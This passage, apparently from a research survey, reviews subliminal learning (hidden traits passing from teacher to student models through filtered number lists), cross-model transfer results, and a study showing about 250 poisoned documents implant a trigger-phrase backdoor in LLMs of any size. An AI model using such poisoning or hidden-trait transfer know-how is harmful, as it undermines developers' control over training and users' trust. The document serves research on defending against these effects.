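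In practice, students usually train on sampled text with a cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low probability on each sampled token (a word or piece of a word). The average step is then $\eta J^{\top} F J d$, where $F$ is a covariance matrix of the predicted tokens. A covariance matrix can't make the inner product negative, so the result still holds, although it might not if the text is filtered.

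The choice of optimizer matters more. With $J = (1, 2)$ again and $d = (1, -0.4)$, a plain gradient step is proportional to $(0.2, 0.4)$, whose inner product with $d$ is 0.04. Doubling the step size for the second parameter alone gives $(0.2, 0.8)$ and an inner product of $-0.12$. Adam also rescales parameters individually, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning occurred with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when both reached a similar training loss. It also occurred only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the rest fixed. These restrictions would be a problem for the theory, which covers plain gradient descent on all the parameters. But neither holds in general, because Tang and colleagues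 obtained transfer in a 160-million-parameter model with plain SGD, both with LoRA and with all weights trainable, after raising the learning rate well above Adam's. However, Blank and colleagues could not replicate a concurrent report of success with SGD using that report's setting.

### What the student picks up

Blank and colleagues identify the carrier of the trait as a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations. They gave the teacher its trait through a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You love cats", and measured the average shift it caused in the activations. Removing that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. The trained student's activations had shifted in a closely aligned direction, and undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the trait.

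They argue that such a vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes the numbers it generates, in ways that depend on the model's weights. Filtering removes the talk of cats, but a student with the same weights can reconstruct the vector from the changes in the numbers.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. Adding identical random noise to the weights of the teacher and student gave both models the same meaningless connections. This made transfer substantially stronger, though the noise itself hardly changed the models' preferences. These connections resemble the single-network quirks that Nakkiran called bugs. Newly trained networks don't share such quirks, but a student copied from the teacher's base model shares them with the teacher.

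The student also tends to acquire more than the teacher's exact trait, as the two-parameter example would suggest. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training on a teacher's output raised the student's log-probability for each of 30 related answers. Training on the output of a teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. All the teachers and students started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

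Students sometimes learn the subject of a teacher's preference but not whether the teacher loves or hates it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. But students of a crimson-hating teacher rarely named crimson as their favourite. Testing for a single trait can therefore give a misleading measure of how much a student has changed.

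### Transfer between different models

Amjith and colleagues, citing Cloud and colleagues, still state that a student with a different base model doesn't learn the trait. The 2026 evidence on this point conflicts.

Blank and colleagues tested transfer between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, two openly available models of similar size, both instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests). Each student trained for the usual short run on the other model's numbers. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 answers that named the teacher's animal, with the student before this training as the baseline.

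| Teacher and student | Animal | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo to Qwen | Cat | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo to Qwen | Dog | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| OLMo to Qwen | Tiger | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen to OLMo | Cat | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen to OLMo | Dog | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen to OLMo | Tiger | 6.2 | 11.3 |

When teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B, the cat rate rose from 2.0% to 67.7%, averaged over six training runs. Blank and colleagues conclude that transfer does not occur between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo. OLMo's dog result is slightly above its baseline, but the reported uncertainty covers only the sampling of answers, and a second training run might differ by more than 1.3 points. Using models from the same family didn't help either. When Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters were trained on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's numbers, their rates changed by between $-3.7$ and $+0.7$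 points.

Tang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with smaller models that had no instruction tuning. They used the Pythia and OLMo families, which include versions that differ only in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or their pretraining corpus. They fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then trained students on the teachers' numbers under many different settings. They measured the probability that a student gives that animal as the next word, and counted a run as a success only if this probability exceeded the highest value among control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

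The gains in the table are medians over the successful runs alone, in percentage points above the matched control.

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
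| OLMo, corpus only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so transfer does not require any of shared starting weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture. Gains are much larger when the whole model is shared, and typically small otherwise. Some individual gains without a shared model were still large, up to 61.1 points between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

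"Starting weights" can mean the weights at the start of fine-tuning or the random weights at the start of pretraining. The derivation concerns the first, so it applies only to the two "same model" rows. Models pretrained from the same random weights on different data have different weights by the time they are fine-tuned on the numbers. A shared random start still helped in Pythia, where the median gain was 6.0 points with it and 0.8 without it, which recalls how much starting weights mattered for pretrained image victims. It made no clear difference in OLMo.

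### What could reconcile the two results

The two findings need different kinds of evidence. One reliable example of transfer without a shared property is enough to show that the property is unnecessary, and Tang and colleagues searched many settings for such examples. Blank and colleagues tried six combinations of teacher, student and animal with one training recipe. If each combination had the 14% success rate that Tang and colleagues found between Pythia and OLMo, all six would fail about 40% of the time.

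The baselines differ too. In four of the six cases, Blank and colleagues' students fell below the untrained model, by up to 5.8 points. Training on any lists of numbers may make a model name these animals less often. Without a control student trained on neutral numbers, the size of that drop is unknown, and it could hide a real gain of two or three points. Blank and colleagues also measured only the teacher's own animal, so they would have missed gains in related ones.

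Training went further in the Pythia experiments, and the strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. This can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo students in the same study showed transfer with little of that damage. The remaining differences are in the models. Those in the Pythia and OLMo study had at most 1 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, while those in the other study had 7 billion parameters and were instruction-tuned. Pythia and OLMo-1B also have similar tokenizers (the rules that divide text into tokens), which may make it easier for one to learn from the other's numbers.

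The signal may also be simpler in small models. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher produced each number, then drew new lists from those frequencies, ignoring order and context. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling a teacher's numbers sharply reduced the effect. A different model could also learn a preference for certain numbers, whereas learning a subtle dependence on context may require the teacher's own weights. However, cross-model transfer succeeded at least as often in OLMo as in Pythia, even though OLMo's artificial lists kept less of the effect, which counts somewhat against this idea.

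The second half of Tang and colleagues' study is weaker evidence for cross-model transfer than it appears. In these experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, but those probabilities include the teacher's probability for the word "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer within one model and left almost none from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Much of the cross-model effect is probably ordinary imitation of visible preferences.

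The results support a weaker version of the claim that subliminal learning is specific to one model. Large effects are mostly confined to one model, but small effects can cross between models under favourable conditions. Nobody has yet run the decisive comparison, which would repeat the Qwen and OLMo-3 test with matched controls and a wide range of training settings.

Tang and colleagues also paired checkpoints from different points in a single pretraining run. Some were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse. A formula that multiplies a teacher factor by a student factor, with a correction for how close the checkpoints are, explained 95% to 98% of the variation among Pythia checkpoints. A cosine alone can't explain why the roles matter, but gradient lengths could, as with the poisons that passed more easily from ResNet-20 to VGG13 than back. A base model whose trait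 loss has a small gradient needs a larger parameter change to acquire the trait, and so may leave a larger trace in its outputs. The formula's success suggests that, within one run, such differences in strength matter more than differences in direction, and that measuring alignment alone would miss most of what determines transfer.

### The same poison in models of different sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how a fixed set of poisons affects very different models. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisons implanted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size. It failed with 100 documents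 and worked on all the models with 250, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The experiment didn't use a surrogate to compute these documents, so it can't show which surrogates transfer best. Like the experiments with artificial image patterns, it uses an association that every victim can learn directly. It does test how the victim's size affects its sensitivity to poison. The complexity explanation predicts that more complex victims are more sensitive, but sensitivity was almost constant across a twentyfold range of sizes. Two opposing effects might have cancelled out, because larger models could have learned faster from each poisoned document while more clean text diluted the poison. Souly and colleagues partly checked this by training the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which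 also made little difference.

In the image experiments of Fowl and colleagues, by contrast, a one-tenth share of clean images was enough to undo the poison. The results probably differ because clean images contradict what the model learns from the poisoned ones, whereas clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase and so have little effect on what the model does after it. In the inverse-Hessian formula, clean documents would add little curvature in the direction the poison moves the parameters.

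The training schedule still had some influence. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. They also compared three schedules that had all made a backdoor work almost perfectly. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors at different rates, so models that had seemed equally poisoned already differed before that training. Three runs are too few to say which schedules make a backdoor last.

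### Whether small models predict the effect of data on large ones

Surrogates are usually smaller than their victims, so it matters whether changing the training data has the same effect at both sizes. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, measured this for ordinary changes of data. They trained language models of several sizes on ten training sets, some from single sources such as Wikipedia and some chosen by selection methods, and recorded each model's loss on six test sets. They then checked whether the training sets that raised or lowered a small model's loss did the same for a 760-million-parameter model.

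This is a training-time counterpart of gradient alignment. Let $a$ be the gradient of the small model's test loss with respect to the weight given to each training example, and $b$ the same gradient for the large model. A small change $\delta$ in those weights changes the two losses by about $a^{\top}\delta$ and $b^{\top}\delta$. If the components of $\delta$ vary independently with equal variance, the correlation between the two changes is

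$$\frac{a^{\top} b}{\|a\|_2 \, \|b\|_2},$$

the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In evasion the corresponding vectors describe how finished models respond to a changed input, and here they describe how two learners respond to changed training data. The measurement also avoids a problem with exact derivatives through training, which can reflect tiny ripples in the outcome, because it uses changes of realistic size.

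On most test sets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 1/175 of the computation, correlated strongly with those of the large model. The smallest model, with 40 million parameters and 1/370 of the computation, still predicted the large model's losses well on four test sets but poorly on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Small models could be good predictors even when their own answers were no better than chance, so a surrogate can be useful without being accurate. Correlations generally rose as the small model approached the large one in scale. Like most of the SVM results, this favours matching the surrogate to the victim over choosing the simplest surrogate.

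A second experiment, on image classifiers, estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's loss on a test image. It then tested whether estimates from a small network could rank the largest network's losses after training on different random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was 0.21 with estimates from the largest network itself and 0.19 with estimates from a network a thousand times smaller, so the small network was almost as good a source. But even the largest network's own estimates predicted its losses poorly, which Khaddaj and colleagues attribute to imperfect estimates and chance in training. Most of the large network's response to changes in its training data therefore remains unpredicted, and the two networks may differ in that part.

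High correlations across natural datasets also don't guarantee that a poison will transfer, because they show agreement only along the directions in which those datasets differ. Suppose two models have gradients $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. The gradients have a cosine of $-0.8$, yet the models' responses correlate perfectly if every tested change involves only the first component. An attacker can instead choose data that changes the second component, to which the models respond in opposite ways. The number lists in subliminal learning may also differ from natural text in directions that the natural datasets don't test. Small and large language models respond alike when Wikipedia replaces another source of text in their training data, but Qwen2.5 models of other sizes did not respond to a cat-loving teacher's numbers as the teacher's own base model did.
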